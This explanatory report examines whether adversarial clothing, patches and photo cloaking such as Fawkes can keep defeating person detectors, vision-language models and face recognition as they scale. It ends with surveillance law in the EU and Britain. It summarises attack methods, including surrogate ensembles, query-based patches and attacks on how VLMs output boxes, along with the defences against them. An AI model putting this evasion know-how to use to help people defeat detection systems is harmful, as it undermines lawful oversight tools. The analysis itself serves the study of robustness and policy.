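Such protection can disappear once attackers target the new design. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that attacks built for convolutional detectors are much less effective on transformers, then shows that attacks on the attention calculation itself work on two transformer detectors. These attacks change the pixels of a digital image. An earlier study of digital attacks, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), found that attacks transferred between related transformers but not well to Faster R-CNN, and suggested combining different types of detector as a defence.

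Patterns designed using other kinds of detector can still fool transformer-based ones. In simulation, Li and colleagues used an old R-CNN detector to design clothing that had a 60% success rate against ViTDet, which is built on a transformer.

### What studies of image classifiers predict

The most systematic measurements of the effect of scale come from image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. Researchers harden a classifier with adversarial training, then let an attacker change every pixel slightly. They usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and lorries.

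Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reported that the best accuracy under attack had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years. They also found that extra computing power produced less improvement in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then trained hundreds of combinations of model and data and fitted a curve to the results. For training pictures of perfect quality, it has the form

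$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $L$ measures the model's error, $N$ is its number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The other symbols are fitted constants, and $E$ is the error that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. A larger model reduces only the first term and more data only the second, so increasing one without the other soon stops helping. By one of their fits, the best use of a hundredfold increase in computing is a model about nine times as large, trained on about 11 times as many pictures.

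Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reached 74%, and the curve levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Training a record-setting model took a little over $10^{21}$, so the gap is up to a billionfold. Better methods improved results without more computation. With the same amount of training computation as the previous record holder, a model less than a third of the size scored 1 point higher.

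Later work on certified defences suggests the same. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before, and that extra data eventually stopped helping unless the model grew too.

These numbers don't apply directly to clothing. The 90% ceiling exists because some of the attacked pictures no longer look like the original object. When three members of the team examined the 2,629 pictures that had fooled their best model, they often misidentified them too, and the team estimated human accuracy on the whole test at about 90%. A person in a loud shirt still clearly looks like a person, so this result doesn't rule out a detector that finds almost everyone. But a shirt can change pixels far more than these tests allow, which makes the detector's task harder.

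Some evidence suggests that hardening a detector against small changes also helps against patterned clothing, since training on faint noise alone gave a detector partial protection in the PBCAT experiments. More data and computing probably bring diminishing returns for detectors too, but nobody appears to have fitted a curve like this one for people in patterned clothes.

### Open-vocabulary detectors and vision-language models

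An ordinary detector learns a fixed list of categories, while an *open-vocabulary* detector looks for whatever a written phrase describes. A *vision-language model* (VLM) gives written answers to questions about a picture, and many can give the coordinates of a box around a person.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested all three kinds in the same way. They had full access to 11 models, computed a patch for each, and pasted it onto the middle of the person in 331 photographs that they hadn't used to compute the patches. They counted only photographs in which the model still located the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, so covering part of the body doesn't explain the failures. They then repeated the test on 999 street scenes recorded from a car.

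| Model | Kind | Parameters | Person not located, photographs | No box at all, photographs | Person not located, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed categories | 9.5 million | 78% | 73% | 86% |
| YOLO26s | Fixed categories | 9.5 million | 65% | 62% | 39% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed categories | 20 million | 62% | 54% | 80% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 76 million | 18% | 16% | 25% |
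| Grounding DINO Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 172 million | 64% | 49% | 62% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Open-vocabulary | 233 million | 55% | 30% | 40% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 1.3 billion | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| InternVL3 | VLM | 2.1 billion | 58% | 57% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL | VLM | 2.1 billion | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| PaliGemma 2 | VLM | 3.0 billion | 55% | 53% | 15% |
| LFM2.5-VL | VLM | 3.1 billion | 14% | 0% | 6% |

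Model size does not predict these results well. InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL have the same number of parameters, yet in the photographs the patch worked almost three times as often against InternVL3. YOLO11s and YOLO26s are also the same size, so the better results of YOLO26s must come from something else, such as its design or training. The two versions of Grounding DINO fit the idea that larger models are more resistant to attack, although they may also differ in training data.

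Much of the difference between the VLMs seems to come from how they output their answers. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin a box with a special marker, and a patch that makes the marker unlikely prevents the whole box. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text, and the patch could usually only shift their boxes away from the person, not prevent them.

Models that write ordinary text look attractive to a seeker running an intruder alarm, because a box in the wrong place still sets it off. But Liang and colleagues note that these models write coordinates whether or not the target is visible, so they might also report somebody in an empty corridor. The experiment didn't measure such false alarms, because every test picture contained exactly one person.

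The low rates could also reflect a weak attack. The search was for a patch that would suppress the start of the box, and a search for one that would produce the answer "nobody is there" might have done better. Rephrasing the question while keeping the same patch raised the failure rate for MiniCPM-V from 9% to between 20% and 43%, and lowered it for InternVL3 from 58% to between 28% and 46%.

A VLM must also be good at finding people who aren't hiding. In the street scenes with no patch, MiniCPM-V located 51% of people and InternVL3 28%, compared with 66% to 91% for the six detectors. Either model would miss many more ordinary pedestrians than the detector it replaced.

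Some of the photographs happened to show people in adversarial T-shirts designed for older detectors. The shirts no longer worked, and all 11 models located at least 95% of the wearers. But when the researchers searched for a new patch that would fool the newer models and pasted it onto those pictures, YOLO11s and YOLO26s failed every time.

Liang and colleagues did not print their patches, which covered only part of the torso. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) designed whole outfits in camouflage colours and reported an average success rate of 86% across a range of detectors in simulation. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 worked 76% of the time against the older YOLOv5 and 63% against YOLO26. When filmed, the clothes worked more than 90% of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage almost never did. The paper doesn't report the filmed results separately for each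 detector, so the YOLO26 figure comes only from simulation.

### Models that describe footage

A seeker can also use a VLM to describe what happens in a recording and then search the descriptions. A pattern that makes the model describe its wearer as something else could defeat such a search without hiding the wearer.

Researchers have begun to test attacks on vision-language models (VLMs) in the physical world. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that people wore on their clothes in front of thermal cameras, indoors and outdoors. It led VLMs to misinterpret the scene, but was less effective at the longest distances. The researchers stress that the patch isn't designed to hide its wearer. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that used projected light instead,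 and notes that most earlier attacks on VLMs were only digital.

No published test appears to have used a large, current VLM to describe video of people wearing printed clothes. Liang and colleagues used only models with under 4 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a device near the camera. A seeker who sends footage to a data centre could use a much larger model.

### What computing power buys the hider

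A hider who doesn't know which model a camera uses can compute a pattern on several models at once and hope that it works on others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much each additional model helps. They made small changes to pictures using up to 64 classifiers, and counted how often an unfamiliar classifier then gave a particular wrong answer. The success rate $S$ followed

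$$S=\alpha\log T+C,$$

where $T$ is the number of models and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target. Each doubling therefore adds the same amount. Suppose one model gives a success rate of 10% and each doubling adds 8 points. Two models would give 18%, and 64 models, after six doublings, 58%. The last doubling costs 32 extra models and helps no more than the first, which costs one.

Using more models also helped against classifiers with defences, including adversarially trained ones. With a set of models that had learned to match pictures with captions, the team fooled GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, more than 90% of the time. VLMs were generally harder to fool than classifiers, but the largest of the three open VLMs wasn't the hardest to fool.

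This trend favours the hider, and the time and memory needed are falling. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes a method that uses only some of the models at each step of the search. In one comparison, the method cut the time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and the memory from 18 to 11 gigabytes, while the average success rate barely changed (45.2% and 44.4%).

Both studies changed image files, and nobody has published a similar curve for clothing. The closest filmed evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used three versions of one detector to design an outfit. The outfit also worked against defences they hadn't used in the design, but they didn't test whether using 30 detectors would have been better than using three.

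Patterns may also transfer because models learn from the same pictures. A 2021 study by Staff and colleagues, cited by Bayer and colleagues, found that attacks carried over better between detectors when their training sets overlapped more. All 28 detectors in the 2024 comparison had learned from COCO, a public collection that many developers use. Laboratory tests may therefore overstate how well a pattern would work on a commercial camera whose maker trained the detector on its own footage. That would fit noRecognition's reported results, which were much worse against a detector extracted from a camera than against a public one. Private training data may help the seeker more than additional parameters, at least until somebody copies the model.

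AI image generators haven't yet given hiders patterns that work better. In APDE, two methods based on generators left detectors' AP at 73 and 71 on average, compared with 34 for the 2019 method, which adjusts pixels directly. A generator restricts the search to pictures that look natural, which seems to exclude many of the most effective patterns. Defences raised AP much less against generated patches, but it also had less room to rise. With NutNet in place, AP was still higher against the generated patches (about 81) than against the 2019 ones (72). No outside test has compared the patterns from noRecognition's model with those from an ordinary search.

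### Who gets more for the money?

Making a pattern takes less computing power than hardening a detector. At the speed that Wang and colleagues report, one *AdvTiles* pattern takes about 16 hours, while PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards to train a single detector. In the repeated rounds of attack and retraining by Bayer and colleagues in 2026, each new patch needed only a small set of pedestrian photographs, but each hardened detector had to train on all of COCO again. The patches from later rounds also transferred better to other YOLO models, so if a hardened detector leaked, hiders could use it to make a pattern that works against more models than one made from the original detector.

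A hider with less computing power can sometimes use the seeker's instead. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) learns from the detector's outputs on test images, without a copy of the model. One version succeeded against YOLO with a median of 529 queries, half as many as the standard version needed. Against YOLOS, a transformer, the attack had a 59% success rate. A seeker can make this harder by limiting the number of queries, and a street camera normally returns no results to the hider at all.

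The seeker can spread the cost of training over thousands of cameras but has to pay to run the model on every frame, whereas a hider's printed shirt uses no computing once it is made. PaliGemma 2 has more than 300 times as many parameters as YOLO11s, so the seeker could compromise by running a small detector continuously and a large model on one frame every five seconds. At FarSight's seven frames a second, the large model would process one frame in 35 and get about two chances to find someone during a ten-second crossing. These checks would help most if the large model missed different people from the small one, which none of these studies measured.

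To find out whether size itself protects a detector, researchers would have to train one design at several sizes on the same pictures, then compute a new pattern for each version with the same amount of searching. They would film people wearing the printed patterns or a control garment, then repeat the experiment with more data instead of more parameters. If new patterns worked less often as the model grew, a seeker could calculate how much more computing power it takes to find each extra person. If only the old patterns stopped working, a larger model would protect the seeker only until hiders computed new ones.

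## Who gets the last move over months and years?

The seeker gets the last move against anyone who appears in stored footage, because the recording stays the same while the software that searches it improves. When the detection is live, the hider can move last by putting on a new pattern after the seeker has installed a detector, but this helps only if the hider can find out what the detector misses. A hider is therefore more likely to avoid an alert today than to stay unidentified for good.

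### Photographs that lost their protection

The clearest evidence comes from photographs rather than clothes. Companies such as Clearview AI collect pictures that people post online and use them to build face-recognition systems. Fawkes, a free program that University of Chicago researchers launched in 2020, makes tiny changes to people's pictures before they post them. The changes give the pictures misleading templates, so an unaltered picture from a security camera should no longer match them. This is a form of *data poisoning*, or tampering with the data that somebody else's model relies on. *Fawkes* (2020), the paper that introduced the program, reports 100% protection against systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but warns that a later workaround could expose pictures that people had already posted.

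Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, showed how this could happen, using more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, they altered 70% of one celebrity's pictures, as if that person had posted them online, and tested on the other 30%, unaltered. Each recogniser compared each test picture with all the stored ones and returned the name on the closest match. One standard recogniser got the name wrong 55% to 77% of the time, depending on which program had altered the pictures, compared with 8% for people whose pictures were unaltered.

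Because Fawkes is public, a seeker can run it on any pictures and train on the results. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with half the celebrities, training the recogniser to give similar templates to altered and unaltered pictures of the same person. The error rate for people who had used Fawkes, or a similar program called LowKey, then fell to the average for everyone else. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attacker can respond to each new version of the model, because people can't change pictures that a company has already copied.

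A seeker can also wait for a better recogniser. The 2020 version of Fawkes fooled only the recogniser it was designed for. An April 2021 version fooled several others, but not the newer recogniser MagFace or a version of OpenAI's CLIP model that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the adapted CLIP.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about time than they may seem. MagFace appeared a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the failures partly show that the programs didn't work on unfamiliar models. A separate experiment with image classifiers tested the effect of time more directly. Researchers altered pictures to fool four leading classifiers from 2015, then tried them on other models. The changes worked well on models from the same period but hardly at all on later ones.

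Switching to a better program doesn't protect the old pictures. When the researchers altered all of a person's pictures with the updated Fawkes, the recogniser it was designed to fool was wrong every time, but when they altered half with the old version and half with the new one, the error rate was only 6%. The recogniser needs just one usable stored picture, so a single unaltered photograph can also undo most of the protection. However, in University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Shan, a Fawkes developer, said that it works as long as altered pictures outnumber unaltered ones. The claims may differ because the Fawkes team had considered a recogniser that learns from all of a person's pictures together.

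Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there is no arms race. Once a seeker finds a method that works on pictures posted up to 2021, say, it can use those pictures and ignore everything posted later. A face changes slowly enough that pictures of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30, so the user's changes to a picture have to defeat every recogniser that anyone builds for perhaps a decade.

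### How much of this applies to clothes

Anyone hiding from a recording camera faces a similar problem, because they can't change what it has already recorded. They can wear a different pattern tomorrow, but today's has to fool every program that anyone runs on the footage before its owner deletes it.

Besides changing the model, a detective searching a recording can lower the confidence cut-off and accept a box from any of several detectors, because a few hundred false boxes matter much less in one recording than in a live system. Programs that are too slow for live video, such as the masking program PAD, also become usable. If the clip is short, an officer could just watch it, so a pattern mainly protects its wearer in an archive when there is too much footage for people to watch.

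Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) describes a clear number-plate sticker, demonstrated by the journalist Benn Jordan, that confuses plate-reading software but leaves the plate legible to people. If the camera has saved a picture, anyone who looks at it can read the number.

The comparison with Fawkes is limited, though, because the experiments assumed that every collected picture came with the right name, as pictures from social-media profiles often do. Surveillance footage comes without names. A later detector that finds someone in a patterned coat only draws a box around them, and the seeker still needs a face, a walk or a link to another camera to identify the person.

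The outcome also depends on whether the hider disguises information or removes it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues excluded methods that remove or replace the face from their argument, because even a person can't identify someone from features that aren't in the picture. A patterned shirt leaves the wearer's outline visible, so a better detector could find it. Goggles and a snood hide parts of the face from every future model, although newer recognisers made better use of the remaining parts in the trial by Petrelli and colleagues. Covering up is therefore safer than wearing a pattern for someone who wants to stay unidentified permanently, but cameras still record their build and walk.

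It is unclear whether printed patterns lose their effect as quickly as altered photographs. Fawkes makes almost invisible changes to a photograph, while clothes can change most of the pixels on a person's body. The adversarial T-shirts in Liang and colleagues' photographs no longer worked on recent models, but in the *AdvReal* simulations, a patch computed on YOLOv2 still usually fooled YOLOv12, which came out eight years later. Installing the latest detector may therefore defeat some old patterns and leave others nearly as effective as before. Training the detector on the patterns themselves would be more dependable.

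Finally, a later search is possible only if the camera saved the footage. If Swearingen is right that Flock's camera saves a picture only when detection confidence is high enough, a car that avoids detection also stays out of the archive. A CCTV system that records continuously keeps footage of the car even if software fails to detect it at the time.

Deletion limits the seeker in the same way. Suppose each new detector independently has a 20% chance of finding a particular hider in a recording. The hider has an 80% chance of escaping if the owner deletes the footage after trying one detector, but only a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) if the owner keeps it long enough to try five. Devon & Cornwall Police ordinarily keep footage for up to 31 days, which leaves little time for a new generation of software to arrive, but an investigation can extend that limit.

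### The live encounter

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the advantage reverses when people change their appearance at the moment of recognition. The seeker then has to commit to a detector first, and the hider can choose a pattern to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, designed an outfit to fool an adversarially trained detector.

But those researchers had a copy of the detector. Most pedestrians don't find out whether their last attempt worked, because a camera gives no sign when it detects them. A hider who can't test a pattern may move last, but does so without knowing how the detector was last changed.

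The hider's opportunity also ends when the seeker updates the software. A company that runs face recognition on its own servers can change it for all users at once. In early 2021, the Fawkes team found that Microsoft's Azure service had started to recognise people in pictures altered by Fawkes. According to NDTV, Fawkes developer Emily Wenger said, "We don't know what happened." BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the team saw evidence of adversarial training against Fawkes. The change came within about half a year of the program's launch, whether Microsoft meant to counter it or improved Azure for other reasons.

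The team then updated Fawkes, and it fooled Azure again. The update helped people posting new pictures, but it did not protect pictures that companies had already collected.

Other companies have responded differently. When Cap_able's knitwear drew publicity, NtechLab said that its face recognition still worked. Flock announced new controls six days after the Def Con demonstration, but *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (Duffy, 2026) links them to fears about surveillance and police misuse, not to patterned cars.

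Detectors that run inside cameras can be slower to update than a cloud service, because the seeker has to send new software to every device, and an old processor may be too weak to run it. By Harvey's account, security systems took about three years to switch from Viola-Jones to neural networks. Old and new detectors work side by side during a change like that.

A partly updated network can still be a serious problem for the hider. If an operator has updated 10% of its cameras, someone who passes one camera has a 90% chance of encountering only the old software, but someone who passes 20 cameras chosen at random has a chance of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Slow updates therefore help a burglar at one back door far more than a protester crossing a city.

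Hiders' tools go out of date as well. The Fawkes team last updated its tool in May 2022, by which time people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times, and it was still available in early 2026. BGR suggests testing it by asking a chatbot whether an altered and an unaltered picture show the same person. A wrong answer would be encouraging, but it would be only weak evidence that Fawkes can fool a police system and no evidence that it will fool next year's models.

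### Keeping a pattern secret

A seeker can't train on a pattern that nobody outside the project has seen. Secrecy therefore helps a hider, but it is hard to keep a pattern secret while helping many people. Fawkes had to be public so that ordinary users could run it, which also gave seekers an unlimited supply of examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used such examples to train a program that spotted altered pictures with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall, meaning that almost every picture it flagged was altered and it missed almost no altered pictures. They point out that police could use a program like this to single out people who try to hide.

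Clothes on sale have the same weakness, since a camera manufacturer can buy them too. noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns offline and also varies them. It planned runs of 50 of each product, with each item carrying a pattern generated for one person, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Training a detector on one customer's T-shirt might then do little to expose the next customer.

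Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered a similar idea for photographs, in which each user's changes would depend on a secret random choice. They thought it might defeat seekers who train on the program's output, but no existing program did this, and designing one was an open problem. The idea also wouldn't help against a seeker who waits for better models. The noRecognition patterns may also be vulnerable to such training if they all exploit the same few errors, because a detector could learn to correct those errors from a small sample.

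Wearing a pattern in front of a recording camera also puts its secrecy at risk, because the seeker then has footage of it, though they may not realise it. A successful evasion triggers no alert, so a guard, a second sensor or a later search has to find the missed person before engineers can add the footage to their training data. One person who wears a pattern occasionally could keep it secret for years, but it would be hard to overlook if thousands wore it.

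### When both sides spend more

Work on military and computer security offers a way to think about where this leads. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides of a conflict increase their spending, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later. In one of their models, attackers and defenders search for flaws in a piece of software:

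$$E[S]=\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of flaws, $A$ and $D$ are the numbers that the attacker and defender can expect to find, and $E[S]$ is the expected number that only the attacker finds. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides spend the same. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, because the two sides probably haven't found the same five. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

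For a camera system, the hider is the attacker and the seeker is the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. Whether a camera system meets them depends on whether the points to defend are a detector's errors or the entrances to a building.

| Condition | Errors in one detector | Entrances to one building |
|---|---|---|
| An attack fails at a fully defended point | Roughly true: training cut one outfit's success from 96% to 5.5% | Unproven: some clothes fool visible and thermal detectors together |
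| With enough money, the defender can cover every point | No sign of this: new patches still worked after up to five rounds of training | Plausible: most buildings have few entrances |
| With less money, the defender leaves gaps | True: a new outfit succeeded in 77% of frames | True: some doors may have only an ordinary camera |
| One gap is enough for the attacker | True, if the hider can find it | True for getting in, but not for passing every camera inside |

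It is doubtful that a detector's errors meet the condition that the seeker can eventually cover them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as an example of a conflict that probably fails this condition. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If both sides double their missiles, the same share gets through, so twice as many hit the ship. Something similar could happen with cameras. If each hider faces two independent checks that each miss half the time, 25 out of 100 hiders escape, or 250 out of 1,000. Each hider's chance of escape stays the same, but the police miss ten times as many people.

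A building's entrances fit the model better, so heavy spending could eventually favour the seeker there. Someone crossing a city, however, has to get past every camera, so one badly defended camera doesn't help if the next one works. This favours the seeker at any level of spending.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender does better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. This is another argument for hiders to keep their methods secret, because a seeker can run a published method and train on the patterns it produces. Hiders who use an unusual method are more likely to find errors that the seeker has missed.

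Their model has only one round of spending. They expected that more rounds usually wouldn't change the result, but they hadn't studied this in depth. Stored footage is probably an exception. The hider's effort stops on the day of the recording while the seeker's can continue, so later spending can only help the seeker. In the example with ten flaws, if the hider has found five, the expected number still usable falls from 2.5 to 1 to zero as the seeker's discoveries rise from five to eight to ten.

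### What each move costs

An individual can try to hide at little cost. The products in the Mozilla Foundation's review cost between $8 and $770, and noRecognition originally asked its supporters for $5,000 to pay for fabric, cameras and computing.

Retraining takes more computing power, but PBCAT's 44 hours on eight graphics cards work out to about two minutes on one card per camera for an operator with 10,000 cameras. Engineers would also have to test and distribute the new model, which could easily cost more than the computing. If the update defeats a garment that 1,000 people bought for $770 each, replacing all the garments would cost $770,000. The operator therefore has good reason to respond to a popular product, but much less reason to retrain a whole network because of one person with a home-made shirt.

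A hardened model may also be less accurate on ordinary people, which isn't worthwhile if few people are hiding. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided most of this loss of accuracy in face recognition by running the most accurate model first and using the more robust one only when the first model's confidence was low, so fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures went through both.

Replacing cameras is a different kind of expense because the seeker has to buy and install each one. An operator with 10,000 outdated cameras needs to train a new detector only once, but may need 10,000 new devices to run it on site. The operator could instead keep the old cameras and run the detector on a central server, using either live video or recordings. Old hardware may therefore protect a hider from an immediate alert for years, but not from a search of the same footage a week later.

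## What does the balance mean for surveillance and for those who oversee it?

Evasion mainly protects people who expect the cameras and prepare for them, while the system keeps scanning everyone else. As more wanted people learn to hide, police find fewer of them but still scan just as many passers-by. Laws can shift the balance more abruptly than software can. By late 2026, the European Union had banned most live face recognition by police, while police in England and Wales could temporarily make it a crime to cover one's face at some protests. The British government plans to require independent tests of these systems for bias, but has not announced any tests with people who are trying to hide.

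### Who is protected, and who is still scanned

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people walk past a police camera, and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system flags nine of the ten and also raises 100 false alerts, so about one alert in 12 is correct. If five of the ten learn to evade the system completely and it still flags nine-tenths of the other five, it finds an average of 4.5 wanted people. The false alerts stay at 100 because they come from people who aren't hiding. About one alert in 23 is then correct, and the police scan about 22,000 people for each wanted person they find, up from 11,000.

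The example assumes a high rate of false alerts. At the lower rate that London's police recorded in the year to September 2025, a crowd of 100,000 would produce a single false alert about one time in three. Officers would waste very little time, and the main harm from evasion would be missed arrests. But the other 99,990 people would still go through an identity check. The civil-liberties organisation Statewatch objects to this check in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, arguing that live scanning reverses the presumption of innocence because police compare members of the public with custody images against their will.

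The police case for facial recognition rests on arrests, which suggest that many wanted people don't hide from cameras, or don't hide well. *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, cites 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police between September 2024 and September 2025, roughly one for every 3,000 faces scanned. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to another 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap.

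These totals don't include wanted people who walked past unnoticed. The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but it is hard to know how much the cameras contributed without figures for a similar area that had no cameras.

Some of the people a system is looking for will probably evade it more often than others. A professional thief has a lot to lose and time to prepare, whereas someone who missed a court date may not know that the police want them. As evasion spreads, the police may increasingly catch people who are careless or unaware that they are wanted. If the police respond by adding gait recognition or thermal cameras, they will also collect more information about everybody else in the street.

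### Protection or protest?

Supporters of anti-surveillance fashion present it as both protection and protest. Oshinsky (2020), in *The Makeup Disrupting Protest Surveillance Tech*, discussed disguise as a way for Americans to exercise their right to protest with some anonymity. Vice (2020) reported that dazzle make-up stopped an iPhone from recognising its owner, but described the project's goal as making people aware of constant surveillance. Make-up can raise that awareness even if it doesn't fool police cameras.

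Keyes (2021), in *Now You See It*, criticised anti-surveillance make-up as an "individualistic fashion statement" passed off as effective resistance. On this view, the problem needs political change rather than an individual remedy. A dispute over "smart" cameras at Rome's Olympic Stadium illustrates the difference. In 2023, the investigative outlet IrpiMedia revealed that the Interior Ministry was using them. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority told the ministry that the cameras lacked an adequate legal basis and demanded that it suspend them. The ministry complied the next day, which protected every spectator, including those who had never heard of adversarial clothing.

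But it came two years after the first report, and someone who wants to join a demonstration this weekend can't wait that long. Keyes's criticism is strongest if people who buy a patterned shirt feel they have done enough and stop pressing for new rules. But the shirt could help bring about political change if it draws them into a campaign. Nobody appears to have measured which happens more often. Weckert's shirt and Swearingen's wrapped car did at least lead journalists to write about particular cameras and the people who run them.

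Dazed's *How to hide from Big Brother* (2014) raised the related objection that surveillance doesn't fall equally on everyone. The participants in the make-up project it described were all white or fair-skinned women. Bold make-up may be risky for people the police already tend to stop, even if people the police would ignore can treat it as a game.

### Banning the search

Where the law bars police from running live searches, people don't need disguises against them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from identifying people at a distance from live images in places open to the public (real-time remote biometric identification), with three exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these exceptions as narrow. They cover searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, responding to serious threats to life or of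 terrorism, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes.

Each use also needs specific authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's preamble. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a banned use in which police set up mobile face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. British police do something very similar from vans on public streets.

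The Act instead classes face searches of recorded footage as "high-risk", and police may carry them out under certain conditions, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. The high-risk rules for these searches won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. General data-protection law applies until then. EU law therefore restricts live searches, where hiders already have their best chance, more tightly than searches of stored footage, where the seeker has the lasting advantage.

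How much the ban restricts police also depends on how governments use its exceptions. Eunews (2026) reported that Italian opposition parties protested in July 2026 against a draft decree on police facial recognition, under the slogan "No to Italy's Big Brother". They accused the government of planning a system incompatible with EU safeguards. The government approved the final decree on 4 August. According to *Italian AI Act decrees*, a summary by the company noze, it allows live identification only in exceptional cases, for limited periods and with a court's prior authorisation. On 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had begun to use the technology and that the EU's rights agency was monitoring privacy concerns. The number and length of the authorisations will determine how many people the cameras scan.

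Britain has no such ban, and the government wants to expand live facial recognition under clearer rules. In November 2026, it announced a law that would let police use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that persistently broke the rules. The government had already invested £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. techUK, which represents technology companies, favours consistent regulation because it expects this to help maintain public support.

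The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies and promises consistency with the rules for private operators, who will get a separate code. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page argues that police and private operators should meet the same standards. This matters to passers-by because a shop's camera can scan as many of them as a police van's can.

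William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the government's direction but wants the new watchdog to have powers of audit, inspection and compliance. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether each use of the technology works, how to measure whether it is necessary and proportionate, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The government had not put the bill before Parliament when Webster wrote this on 17 November.

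The United States relies more on state and local rules. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face templates, and San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019. Rules for one camera network may achieve little if another company can analyze its footage. Flock has said that it won't add facial recognition to its devices, but Koebler (2026) reported in *Surveillance Finds a Way* that another company, VIDIZMO, offers to run it on footage exported from Flock's system. VIDIZMO presents this to police as closing a gap. A legal limit on facial recognition, whoever runs it, would cover both companies.

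### Banning the disguise

A government can also make hiding a crime. Since 29 June 2026, a police inspector or more senior officer in England and Wales has been able to designate an area around a protest where it is a crime to wear or use an item that conceals identity. The officer must reasonably believe that the protest is likely to involve crimes, or already has, and that the designation would help to prevent or control them. The designation lasts up to 24 hours, and police can extend it by another 24 (Whetton, 2025, *Legislating against concealing identity at protests*). The maximum penalty is a month in prison and a £1,000 fine.

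Police could already order people in some areas to remove masks. But a protester could obey, walk somewhere else and put the mask back on, according to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The new offence is meant to prevent this and stop people from using masks to avoid conviction.

The law gives defences to people who cover their faces for health, religious or work reasons. The civil-liberties group Liberty warns in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that these defences apply only after an arrest or when prosecutors decide on a charge, so police could still arrest a woman in a niqab. Liberty adds that some marginalised groups feel safe at a protest only with their faces covered, because they fear surveillance or *doxxing* (the publication of their private details online).

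In the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a member of the House of Lords called it puzzling that the bill lacked the general defence of reasonable excuse that a parliamentary human-rights committee had proposed. Someone who covers their face to hide from a violent former partner or a foreign government therefore has no specific defence.

These rules affect protesters of all political views. AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests* reported in September 2026 that police would ban masks at both an anti-immigration rally and the counter-demonstration. If police also bring a facial-recognition van, nearly everyone there has to show their face to it or risk arrest. JUSTICE, a law-reform charity, had asked the government to remove the offence from the bill because it pre-empted the public consultation on facial recognition.

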